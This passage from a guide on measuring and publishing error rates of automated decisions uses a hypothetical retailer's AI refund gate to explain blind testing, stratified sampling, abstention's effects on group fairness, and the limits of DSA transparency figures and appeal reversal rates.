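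*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the firearms results, which come from 51 mock cases that 11 examiners worked on over five and a half years. The organisers marked bullets and cartridge cases with ink visible only under ultraviolet light so they could later tell which gun had fired each one. The mock cases went through every stage of the laboratory's work, including the check by a second examiner.

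| Pairs compared | Correct conclusion | Inconclusive | Wrong conclusion | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 | 0 | 386 |
| Different guns | 37 | 106 | 0 | 143 |

The absence of wrong conclusions is encouraging but limited evidence. With no false matches in 143 pairs from different guns, the upper confidence bound on the false-match rate is 2.1%. It rises to 7.8% if we count only the 37 pairs on which examiners reached a conclusion. Both bounds are too low because examiners compared the same bullet with several others, so the pairs were not independent. The organisers also left out 12 further comparisons for which they could not establish the truth, in some cases because the ink had rubbed off.

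Neuman and colleagues also deliberately made the cases difficult, for example by using guns that mark bullets poorly, so the inconclusive rate of about 40% is not an estimate for ordinary casework. In the retailer's terms, Houston ran a suite of hard cases through its whole process without telling the staff, rather than drawing a random sample of live cases. A crime laboratory can't easily use such a sample, because nobody knows for certain which gun fired the bullets in a real case.

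Most error rates that American courts hear come from a different kind of study, in which examiners volunteer and know that researchers will check their answers. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 of these studies and concluded that none can establish how often examiners are wrong. The authors, who are statisticians, object that:

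- no study calculated in advance how many guns, examiners and comparisons it needed
- the guns, ammunition and examiners were not representative of real casework
- nearly all the studies left inconclusive answers out or in effect counted them as correct
- the confidence intervals ignored differences between guns
- most studies did not deal properly with missing answers, which exceeded 30% in one of the largest

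The objection about confidence intervals has the largest effect. A large study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory reported a false positive rate of 0.9% for cartridge cases, with an interval that ended at 1.57%. The study used 37 guns, and some guns leave marks that are much harder to compare than others. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that an interval that allows for these differences extends to at least 18%. An interval would extend about that far if a study tested 18 independent pairs of guns and found no errors, so 18% is best read as a worst case. Still, thousands of answers about 37 guns clearly provide less information about guns in general than the published interval suggests.

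*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, the FBI study, acknowledges that its participants were volunteers but argues that there is no evidence that volunteers perform better than other examiners. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know that the true error rate is higher, but it doesn't make the sample representative, and a court needs an error rate that applies to examiners who didn't volunteer. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, defends the method on the grounds that definite conclusions were rarely wrong. Examiners were also inconclusive more often when the cartridges came from different guns, so an inconclusive answer is some evidence that the guns were different.

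Blind testing has critics too. One forensic scientist told Undark that comparing a single laboratory with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". Peter Stout, who runs the Houston laboratory, accepts that 11 examiners may not represent the roughly 900 in the country, and says realistic mock bullets are hard to make.

People can also make more errors than usual when they know they are being tested. The professional association that investigated the 2023 bullet test found that some examiners had assumed there must be a match, and others had guessed because they misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers. A reviewer who knows that a refund claim is a test might likewise assume it must be fraudulent.

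Cuellar and colleagues recommend blind test cases as a partial remedy for changes in behaviour, and a laboratory in Houston has run them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that the programme did not need a substantial budget increase, although smaller laboratories without a separate quality department would find it harder to copy.

The retailer could do this even more easily. Staff could add 20 mock claims to the 2,000 that reviewers receive each month, which would take about three more hours to review. The resulting error rate would apply only to claims as difficult as the mock ones, so the retailer should use it to monitor its reviewers and calculate its published error rate from the random sample of live claims.

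## Dividing the results into groups and weighting them

A single error rate from the retailer's random sample of live claims can hide a type of claim that the gate handles badly. Suppose that 8,000 of the month's 10,000 claims are routine, such as parcels that never arrived, and 2,000 are complex, such as disputes over the condition of a returned coat. Reviewers are again wrong on 10% of the claims they receive.

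| | Routine | Complex | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Decided by the gate | 7,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong automatic decisions | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Wrong decisions by reviewers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Coverage | 87.5% | 50% | 80% |
| Selective error rate | 0.57% | 8% | 1.5% |
| Whole-process error rate | 1.75% | 9% | 3.2% |

Seven out of eight automatic decisions concern routine claims, so these get most of the weight in the pooled error rate of 1.5%. A reader who saw only that rate couldn't tell that an automatic decision on a complex claim is 14 times as likely to be wrong as one on a routine claim.

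The pooled rate also changes with the mix. If half of the 10,000 claims were complex and the gate treated each type as before, it would decide 4,375 routine claims with 25 errors and 2,500 complex ones with 200:

225 / 6,875 = 3.3%

Coverage would fall from 80% to 69%. This could happen to a retailer that starts selling furniture, even if nobody changes the gate. The separate rates of 0.57% and 8% would stay the same.

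### Choosing the strata

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) describes the same problem in software that reads medical scans. Performance on clinically important groups of cases differed by up to 20%, but this didn't show in the overall figures because large groups dominated them. The weak groups tended to be rare, badly labelled or hard to tell apart from others, or to lack a cue that the software had wrongly learned to rely on. The retailer can look for weak groups with the same traits.

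| Basis | Example for refund claims | Reason to measure separately |
|---|---|---|
| Case type | Missing parcel, damaged goods | The judge needs different evidence |
| Language | Language of the customer's message | The judge may read some languages less well |
| Source | Web form, email, app | Each channel can lose different information |
| Difficulty | Number of documents in the file | Long files leave more room for mistakes |
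| Severity of error | Amount claimed | Wrongly refusing €2,000 does more harm than refusing €20 |
| Affected group | Age band, if the retailer lawfully holds it | The same rule can burden some people more |

EU law also requires the largest online platforms to group results by language. Whatever the basis for grouping, staff have to be able to assign a claim to its stratum without knowing how the gate handled it. If they called a claim "difficult" because the judge got it wrong, the error rate would look very high in the difficult stratum and far too low in the others.

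The retailer should write down its groups before anyone sees the results, because a person who chooses them afterwards can almost always find a division that makes the gate look good or bad. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) asks developers to report why and how they chose each subset. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) fixed their settings, including the size of the smallest group they would report, on one image dataset and then applied them unchanged to a second.

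*meval* (2025), which describes a statistical toolbox, points out that the number of strata grows quickly when they combine several characteristics. Six languages, five claim types and three channels make 90 strata, so 800 labelled claims would average fewer than nine per stratum. It is usually better to publish a separate breakdown for each characteristic and to combine two only where there is a specific reason for concern.

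### Sampling more of the rare claims

A random sample of 800 claims would contain only about 160 complex ones. To learn more about them, the retailer could draw 400 claims at random from each type. If the sample happened to match the true rates, it would look like this:

| | Routine | Complex |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims sampled | 400 | 400 |
| Live claims that each one represents | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong final decisions | 7 | 36 |
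| Decided by the gate | 350 | 200 |
| Wrong automatic decisions | 2 | 16 |

Dividing the 43 mistakes by the 800 claims in the sample gives 5.4%, which is too high because complex claims make up half of the sample but only a fifth of live claims. Each routine claim in the sample represents 20 live ones and each complex claim represents 5, so the estimated number of wrong final decisions is 7 × 20 + 36 × 5 = 320, or 3.2% of the 10,000 live claims.

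The general formula multiplies each stratum's error rate by its share of all cases. Let W be that share, r the error rate in the stratum's sample and n the number of cases sampled from it. Then, adding over all strata:

R = Σ W × r

variance of R = Σ W² × r × (1 − r) / n

Here R is 0.8 × 1.75% + 0.2 × 9% = 3.2%. The variance is 0.0000357, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.60 percentage points. The upper confidence bound is roughly 3.2 + 1.645 × 0.60, or 4.2%. *Stratified simple random sampling*, chapter 4 of an online textbook, gives the same formulas for soil surveys and warns that ignoring unequal sampling rates can seriously bias the result.

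The selective error rate needs different weights because its denominator is the number of automatic decisions. Routine claims are 80% of all claims but 87.5% of automatic decisions:

0.875 × 0.57% + 0.125 × 8% = 1.5%

Weights of 80% and 20% would give 2.1%, which is wrong. In general, if c is a stratum's coverage and s its selective error rate:

selective error rate = Σ (W × c × s) / Σ (W × c)

This is a ratio, and we may have to estimate both its numerator and its denominator from a sample. In the example, the estimate is (2 × 20 + 16 × 5) / (350 × 20 + 200 × 5) = 120 / 8,000. But the retailer's log usually records how many claims of each type the gate decided, so we only need to estimate the error rate for each type.

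Sometimes a group, such as claims from one fraud ring, becomes visible only during the investigation. *Sampling for estimating parameters of domains*, chapter 14 of the same textbook, covers this case. With a simple random sample, the group's error rate can be estimated by the rate among its sampled members, but the precision depends on how many of them the sample happened to include.

Weights can't rescue a suite of hard cases that staff picked by hand, because nobody knows how many live claims each case represents.

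### Dividing a labelling budget

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of labels. It assigns labels to each stratum in proportion to N × S, where N is the number of cases in the stratum and S is the standard deviation of the outcome. For an error rate r, S = √(r × (1 − r)), so strata with higher error rates get more labels for their size. The table compares Neyman allocation with two simpler ways of dividing 800 labels, with standard errors in percentage points.

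| Method | Routine labels | Complex labels | Standard error, all claims | Standard error, complex claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional to number of claims | 640 | 160 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Neyman | 518 | 282 | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| Equal | 400 | 400 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

A simple random sample would have a standard error of 0.62 points, so even the best division makes the overall estimate only slightly more precise. The equal split is nearly as precise overall and much more precise for complex claims, so it is a sensible choice for a retailer that wants to publish both figures.

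The gain is small because claim type only weakly predicts which decisions are wrong. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by how likely a model was predicted to have classified them correctly. This required about a tenth as many labels as random sampling on one dataset and a fifth as many on another, but saved none on a third. The retailer could similarly group automatic decisions by the judge's confidence when drawing the sample, and still publish the results by claim type.

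Neyman allocation also requires the retailer to guess the error rates it is trying to measure. If it guessed 0.1% for routine claims and 30% for complex ones, it would label 173 routine and 627 complex claims, and the standard error would be 0.83 points, larger than with no strata. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes updating the allocation as labels arrive. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses a model's scores in place of a guess, and finds that the same rule can help or harm depending on the judge and the cases.

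When labels cost more in some groups than in others, the rule divides each group's N × S by the square root of its cost per label. If a complex claim takes four times as long to investigate as a routine one, and so costs four times as much to label, the best split is 79% routine and 21% complex, which is almost proportional to the groups' sizes.

### Strata too small to measure

The upper confidence bound shows how little a small stratum can tell us:

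| Labelled decisions in the stratum | Bound with no errors | Bound with one error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Concert tickets account for 3 in 1,000 claims, or only 30 a month. The retailer could investigate all of them, and if it found no mistakes, that month's error rate for tickets would be exactly 0%. The same result would give an upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate for next month's ticket claims.

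Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 of its cases, and otherwise mark it as missing. This is a reasonable minimum for printing a figure, but 25 cases are far too few to show that the error rate is low, because its upper bound is still at least 11%. Below the minimum, the retailer should print the number of cases and "not measured", because a blank or a 0% would suggest that the gate works well for that group.

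The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, uses a model to pick out risky requests for advance benefit payments, which staff then review. According to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), too few flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions to meet the department's 70% minimum. The department therefore published results for only one legally protected characteristic, age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. The model flagged claimants aged 66 or older 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the department urges caution because the older group made up only 0.1% of the data.

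The retailer can also merge small strata. This works best if the cases resemble each other for a reason the retailer can state in advance, such as two kinds of ticket that need the same evidence. A catch-all "other" group can recreate the original problem. If it has 6 errors in 200 decisions, its 3% error rate might combine 1 error in 190 decisions with 5 in the remaining 10. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead fits one statistical model across all the groups. Its estimates were considerably more accurate than those calculated separately for each group, even for groups with fewer than 25 cases. Because these estimates depend on the model's assumptions, the retailer should label them as modelled.

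Small samples also miss large differences. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a 15-percentage-point gap in one group and checked how often a statistical test detected it. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 cases and about 95% with 120 cases. The paper recommends calling an undetected gap "unresolved" and, if harm seems likely, looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses. For ticket claims, staff could check whether the rule or the judge's instructions mention tickets.

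Testing many strata, like testing many thresholds, produces some false alarms by chance. If 20 strata have identical error rates, independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group of patients with everyone else and applies the Bonferroni correction, which for 20 strata means testing each at 0.25%. That makes real gaps in small strata even harder to detect. The retailer could instead follow up an alarm by drawing a fresh sample from that stratum and testing it once.

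### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

A threshold that lowers the average error rate can lower it less for some groups than for others, or even raise it for some. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of images and text. On MultiNLI, where a model classifies how one sentence relates to another, they tightened the threshold until the model answered only half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

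This is probably because models learn misleading cues. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It may then confidently miss the fluid in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A confidence threshold doesn't catch these mistakes because it removes only low-confidence verdicts.

Whether a gap between groups has widened can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the judge is wrong on a quarter of the escalated claims of each type. If the retailer followed every verdict, 3.6% of decisions on routine claims and 16.5% on complex ones would be wrong. With the gate, the error rates for automated decisions are 0.57% and 8%. The difference has shrunk from 12.9 points to 7.4, but the ratio has grown from 4.6 to 14. On MultiNLI, both the difference and the ratio grew.

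Jones and colleagues had more success with models they had trained to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. For these models, abstaining improved accuracy in all groups. The method needs group labels in the training data, so it won't help a retailer that buys its judge from a vendor.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* tries to correct the problem in the gate. Its main test predicted from US data whether people had a high income, with a target coverage of 80%. Ordinary abstention raised one model's accuracy from 78% to 83%. But the rate at which the model wrongly predicted a low income fell only for white men and rose for other groups. The gap in this rate between white men and Black women reached 40 percentage points, wider than with no abstention.

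The proposed gate also looks for verdicts that may be discriminatory. It checks whether a person belongs to a group that the model tends to treat worse, then compares the verdict with the outcomes of similar people inside and outside the favoured group. If the verdict seems unfair and has high confidence, the gate sends it to a reviewer with an explanation. This halved the gap to 20 points, with 80% accuracy. The effect was weaker on data about reoffending.

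If a verdict seems unfair and the model is also unsure, this gate reverses it automatically. A retailer should escalate these cases instead, because reversing a doubtful refusal means paying a claim that may be invalid. The study also didn't test whether reviewers made fairer decisions on the cases they received.

Sahoo and colleagues found that the choice of confidence score affects how often each group gets an automatic decision. They tested three image models on photographs of birds, some with unusual backgrounds, such as a waterbird on land. When the score was the margin between the two most likely answers and the target coverage was 80%, coverage of the least-covered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. Using the top answer's raw score instead narrowed the gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

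The raw score did worse on a second dataset, of everyday objects in six settings. It increased the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one model it didn't reduce the coverage gap at all. The researchers also compared the score with random noise. Adding noise to any score makes coverage more equal, and a gate that escalated claims at random would treat all groups alike but be useless for catching errors. A new score should therefore reduce the gap while adding fewer errors than noise does.

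### Equal error rates with unequal waits

Suppose 9,000 of the retailer's customers write in its main language and 1,000 in a second one. The gate's decisions are equally accurate in both, but it escalates the second group's claims more than twice as often. Automatic decisions take no time, reviewed ones take four days, and reviewers are wrong on 10% of claims in either language.

| | Main language | Second language |
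|---|---:|---:|
| Decided by the gate | 7,400 | 600 |
| Wrong automatic decisions | 111 | 9 |
| Selective error rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Share escalated | 18% | 40% |
| Average wait | 0.7 days | 1.6 days |
| Whole-process error rate | 3.0% | 4.9% |

The equal selective error rates don't show that the second group is worse off. Its customers wait more than twice as long on average, and they get more wrong decisions because more of their claims go to reviewers, who can make mistakes.

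The benefits model shows a similar pattern. It referred non-UK nationals to staff 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff confirmed fraud in a similar share of referrals in both groups (a ratio of 0.97, not significantly different from 1). If the same share of referrals is mistaken in both groups, a non-UK national is about 2.3 times as likely to face a mistaken referral. The median delay for referred requests that were approved was one day, compared with none for requests that no fraud control had flagged.

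Claimants aged 55 to 65 were referred 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. The Department for Work and Pensions considers the overall risk of unfair treatment minimal because staff make every decision on a referred request and the delays are short. It still plans to retrain the model. The short delays support its view, although a single day may matter to someone who needs an advance.

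In other systems, escalation is a much heavier burden. The Home Office uses a tool to decide which couples to investigate for sham marriages. Public Law Project's *Written evidence (NTL0046)* reports that the tool flags couples of Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian nationality at rates of 20% to 25%, higher than for any other nationality. Flagged couples can't marry unless they supply more information and, often, attend an interview and accept home visits.

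A higher escalation rate for one group isn't necessarily unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. The models abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every gender, but on 15% to 18% for younger year groups and 22% to 29% for older ones. The researchers attribute the difference between year groups to harder questions and don't consider it unfair. Their explanation is plausible, and comparing pupils on questions of equal difficulty would test it. The retailer could similarly compare claims of the same type across languages.

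Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) that an uneven escalation rate can itself be unlawful. They consider a lender whose staff see a model's prediction only when the model is confident. Applicants from groups with little past data would more often get a slower, unaided decision that depends on the individual loan officer. The researchers regard this as a disadvantage under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They prefer showing staff every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones. This is a legal argument about hypothetical cases, and they accept that the warnings may not improve decisions. For refund claims, showing every prediction conflicts with the case for hiding the verdict from reviewers.

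The retailer can shorten the second group's wait without showing anyone the verdict, by hiring reviewers who read the language or by moving those claims up the queue. Lowering the threshold for that language would make escalation more equal, but the gate would then decide claims on which the judge is less reliable.

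## Publishing the error rate and keeping it current

The retailer could state on its website, "Our automated refund system is 98.5% accurate." That is correct for the 8,000 claims the gate decided automatically, but most customers would assume it covers every claim. It leaves out the 2,000 claims that went to reviewers, who made most of the mistakes. With those included, accuracy falls to 96.8%. Customers whose claims were refused also can't use the figure to judge how likely the refusal is to be wrong, and 210 of the month's 1,100 refusals (19%) were. Even paying every claim without looking at it would be 90% accurate.

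### A report for the refund gate

Two sentences would be enough to replace the slogan: "We investigated 1,000 randomly chosen claims from September 2026 and found that we had decided 32 (3.2%) wrongly. We refused 21 of the 900 valid claims and paid 11 of the 100 invalid ones." The full report would give the details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to refund a customer's claim |
| Harm of each error | A wrongly paid claim costs the retailer about €200. A wrongly refused one costs the customer about €60 and the retailer €20 |
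| Versions | Judge model and instructions by dated version number, rule 7, reviewers' guidance 3 |
| Dates | Claims from September 2026, report published 1 November 2026, next full test due by April 2027 |
| Sampling | 1,000 of 10,000 claims, chosen by random number on arrival |
| Labels | Two investigators who did not know the decision, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Automatic decisions | 8,000 of 10,000 claims (80%), with the other 2,000 escalated |
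| Reviewers | Three people, about ten minutes per claim, with the judge's verdict hidden |
| Exclusions | None. Claims that lapsed count as refused |
| Known failures | The judge accepts some forged receipts. Concert tickets not measured (3 claims in the sample) |

The next part is the table of decisions in the sample, which we assume happened to match the true rates.

| True status of the claim | Gate accepted | Reviewers accepted | Gate rejected | Reviewers rejected | Total |
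|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid | 744 | 135 | 6 | 15 | 900 |
| Invalid | 6 | 5 | 44 | 45 | 100 |

All the rates follow from it, apart from those for separate groups:

| Measure | Wrong decisions | Observed rate | Upper confidence bound (95%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole process | 32 of 1,000 | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Invalid claims paid | 11 of 100 | 11% | 18% |
| Valid claims refused | 21 of 900 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
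| Decisions by the gate alone | 12 of 800 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Decisions by reviewers | 20 of 200 | 10% | 14% |
| Routine claims | 14 of 800 | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Complex claims | 18 of 200 | 9% | 13% |
| Claims in the main language | 27 of 900 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Claims in the second language | 5 of 100 | 5% | 10% |

The fourth line still includes the 98.5% figure, as its complement, 1.5%, but now the reader can see what it covers. The retailer should also print the average wait in each language (0.7 and 1.6 days), since the error rates don't measure it.

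With nine bounds, at least one is fairly likely to be too low by chance. The retailer should therefore decide before the test which line it will quote in public. The figure for the second language is based on only five mistakes, too few to show that these customers get more wrong decisions than others. A larger sample of their claims next time would help.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

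The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced the largest public collection of error figures for automated decisions. It covers content moderation rather than refunds, but the problems are much the same. Article 15 requires online services to report any use of automated moderation and to include indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Small companies are exempt unless their platform is very large. Article 24 adds the number and outcomes of disputes that users take to independent settlement bodies, and the number of users suspended for misuse. Article 42 requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

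At first each company chose its own format. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these with one template, which applies to data from July 2025 onwards. It asks for three measures of automated moderation, which normally mean:

- accuracy: the share of all assessed posts that the system classified correctly
- precision: the share of removed posts that really broke the rules
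- recall: the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed

If we treat an invalid refund claim like a rule-breaking post, the gate has a precision of 88% (440 of its 500 rejections were right) and a recall of 44% (it rejected 440 of 1,000 invalid claims). Its 98.5% accuracy on the claims it decided is again a poor measure of its performance.

Platforms must give these measures separately for each type of moderation system, justify their choice of indicators and describe how they calculated them. They should also describe, where possible, how the results vary between groups. They may add the accuracy of their human reviewers. There is no numeric field for sample size or a confidence bound. The instructions also specify recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense because recall depends on the rule-breaking posts the system failed to remove.

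### What the first harmonised reports contain

The first reports in the new format came out in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the overall figures from eight platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
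| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

When rule-breaking posts are rare, Facebook can report an accuracy of 100% and still miss nearly half of them. Suppose that 5,000 posts in a million break the rules. At Facebook's rates, the system removes 2,600 of them, misses 2,400 and wrongly removes about 108 other posts. That makes 2,508 errors in a million posts, or an accuracy of 99.7%, which rounds to 100%.

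YouTube's figures are even stranger. If all three describe the same posts, about 1.1% of them broke the rules and the system missed almost all of those. A system that never removed anything would also have been 98.9% accurate. An unusual definition of recall seems more likely than automated moderation that ineffective.

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. Posts that a system correctly leaves alone raise its accuracy but don't affect precision or recall, so accuracy is lowest when there are none of them. With a precision P and a recall R, it is then:

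1 / (1/P + 1/R − 1) = 1 / (1/0.94 + 1/0.95 − 1) = 89.6%

Snapchat reports 84%. The figures may be averages over several systems or countries, or they may come from different samples.

The 93.8% in TikTok's recall column is probably the share of discovered violations that software handled, which would leave out violating posts that nobody found and so wouldn't be recall in the usual sense. Social Media Today reports the same figure for the share of all violating content that TikTok's automated systems dealt with without human review. The precision figure is clearer, because TikTok describes it as a share of its automated enforcement decisions.

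Definitions can also change between reports. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and its next report gave 91.8%, which would mean that the share of wrong decisions rose tenfold in six months. TikTok probably changed what it counted, since the number of items it reported removing also quadrupled, from about 28 million to 112 million. A company that changes its method should publish figures for one period under both the old and the new method, so that readers can tell a change in counting from a change in performance.

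### Criticism of the reports, and what has improved

Trujillo and colleagues found problems at all eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language in multilingual countries such as Belgium, or wherever people post in a language other than the main one.

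The researchers also compared the reports with a public database where platforms must record each moderation decision. The two sources should give the same count of actions that a platform took on its own initiative under its own rules.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
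| YouTube, user content | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

These gaps are in the count of decisions rather than their accuracy, but an unreliable count makes the error rate unreliable too. If 19 million decisions are missing from one record, we can't tell whether the platform drew its accuracy sample from the complete record.

Other critics object to what the reports measure. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether a moderation system works, because that requires people to judge a sample of its decisions. Davy calls the accuracy indicators published under Article 15 so far "essentially meaningless". This seems too harsh for the harmonised reports, since Facebook's reported recall of 52% is useful and unflattering if Facebook uses the normal definition. But the complaint is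 fair for comparisons between platforms, because each one chooses its own method. HIIG's *Counting without accountability* (2025), published before the first of these reports, objected instead that the template doesn't require platforms to explain how they decide individual cases.

The reports have improved in several ways. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, added up the listed categories of removed content in Instagram's first report under the DSA and found that they fell 71.4 million short of the stated total of 76.3 million. Much of the gap was probably spam, which was not listed separately until the second report. Platforms now use the same categories, and the European Commission notes in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that these match the ones in the database. Trujillo and colleagues could therefore check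 the reports with a program. Maynard, in *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*, was able to combine the reports of 30 services in one searchable view.

Corrections are also easier to follow in platforms' reports, because platforms have to label each version and keep all of them online for at least five years. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), for example, lists both versions of Snapchat's report, dated 27 February and 1 April 2026. The retailer should do the same and note what it corrected.

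### Why overturned appeals are not an error rate

The number of decisions an organisation reverses when people complain is the easiest evidence of its mistakes to collect. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, 30% of the 165 million that users appealed through the platforms' own complaint systems. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* finds a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 and describes it as the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate.

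The problem is that people choose what to appeal. Of the retailer's 1,100 refusals in a month, 210 are wrong. Suppose the retailer decides every appeal correctly, and that it first accepts appeals only by letter and later adds a button to its website.

| | Appeal by letter | Appeal by button |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong refusals that customers appeal | 63 of 210 (30%) | 126 of 210 (60%) |
| Right refusals that customers appeal | 27 of 890 (3%) | 178 of 890 (20%) |
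| Total appeals | 90 | 304 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 70% | 41% |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 19% | 19% |

The button almost halves the reversal rate and doubles the number of reversals, although the gate and the reviewers make the same mistakes. Neither 70% nor 41% is close to the true share of wrong refusals, and neither rate includes the 110 invalid claims that the retailer paid.

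Platforms' reversal rates are just as hard to interpret. In Maynard's data, the rates range from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, but SHEIN surely doesn't get 93.5% of its moderation decisions wrong. YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times for complaints it considered clearly unfounded, which may affect who complains. Platforms also decide these internal appeals themselves, so they can uphold their own mistakes.

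Outside reviewers avoid that last problem, but the cases they see are still selected. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body in Dublin that settles disputes between users and platforms. In the year to March 2026, when it reviewed cases where a platform had left up a post reported as hate speech, it overturned the platform's decision 70% of the time, according to its *German Transparency Report* (2026). Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* reports a rate of 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube. Campaign groups had submitted many of the just over 1,400 cases in large batches, presumably picking posts that they believed broke the rules. The 70% is good evidence that platforms leave up many posts that violate their own policies, but it doesn't measure the share of all hate speech reports that they get wrong.

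Dispute results also depend on who supplies evidence. Maynard calculates that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 outside disputes decided in the second half of 2025, and leaves open whether these were the stronger cases. Appeals Centre Europe rules for the user by default if the platform doesn't hand over the disputed content, and it issued more than 7,000 such rulings in the year to March 2026. Many of the platforms' losses therefore probably reflect missing files more than bad moderation.

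Appeals are still useful because successful ones put a rough minimum on the number of mistakes, provided that the reversals are correct. By Maynard's figures, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the second half of 2025. That is 2.8% of the 258.7 million actions that it reported taking on its own initiative, while its precision figure implies that only 2.4% of its automated decisions were wrong. The two percentages cover somewhat different decisions, so they don't prove that the precision is overstated. But many people never appeal, so it is reasonable to ask TikTok how both figures can be right.

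A sudden rise in successful appeals is also a warning. Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Meta later reported to regulators that it had over-enforced during that period, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*. Outsiders could tell from the appeals that something had changed, but not how many posts Meta had wrongly removed.

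### Accuracy duties outside content moderation

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate each system is and which metrics they used. The high-risk category covers some uses in hiring, lending and public benefits. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, examines what "appropriate" accuracy should mean. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, so suppliers need to check which date now applies.

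A refund gate probably isn't high-risk. Even where the duty applies, the supplier's figure describes the system as sold. A lender that adds its own thresholds and reviewers changes the process and its error rate, and would have to measure the new rate.

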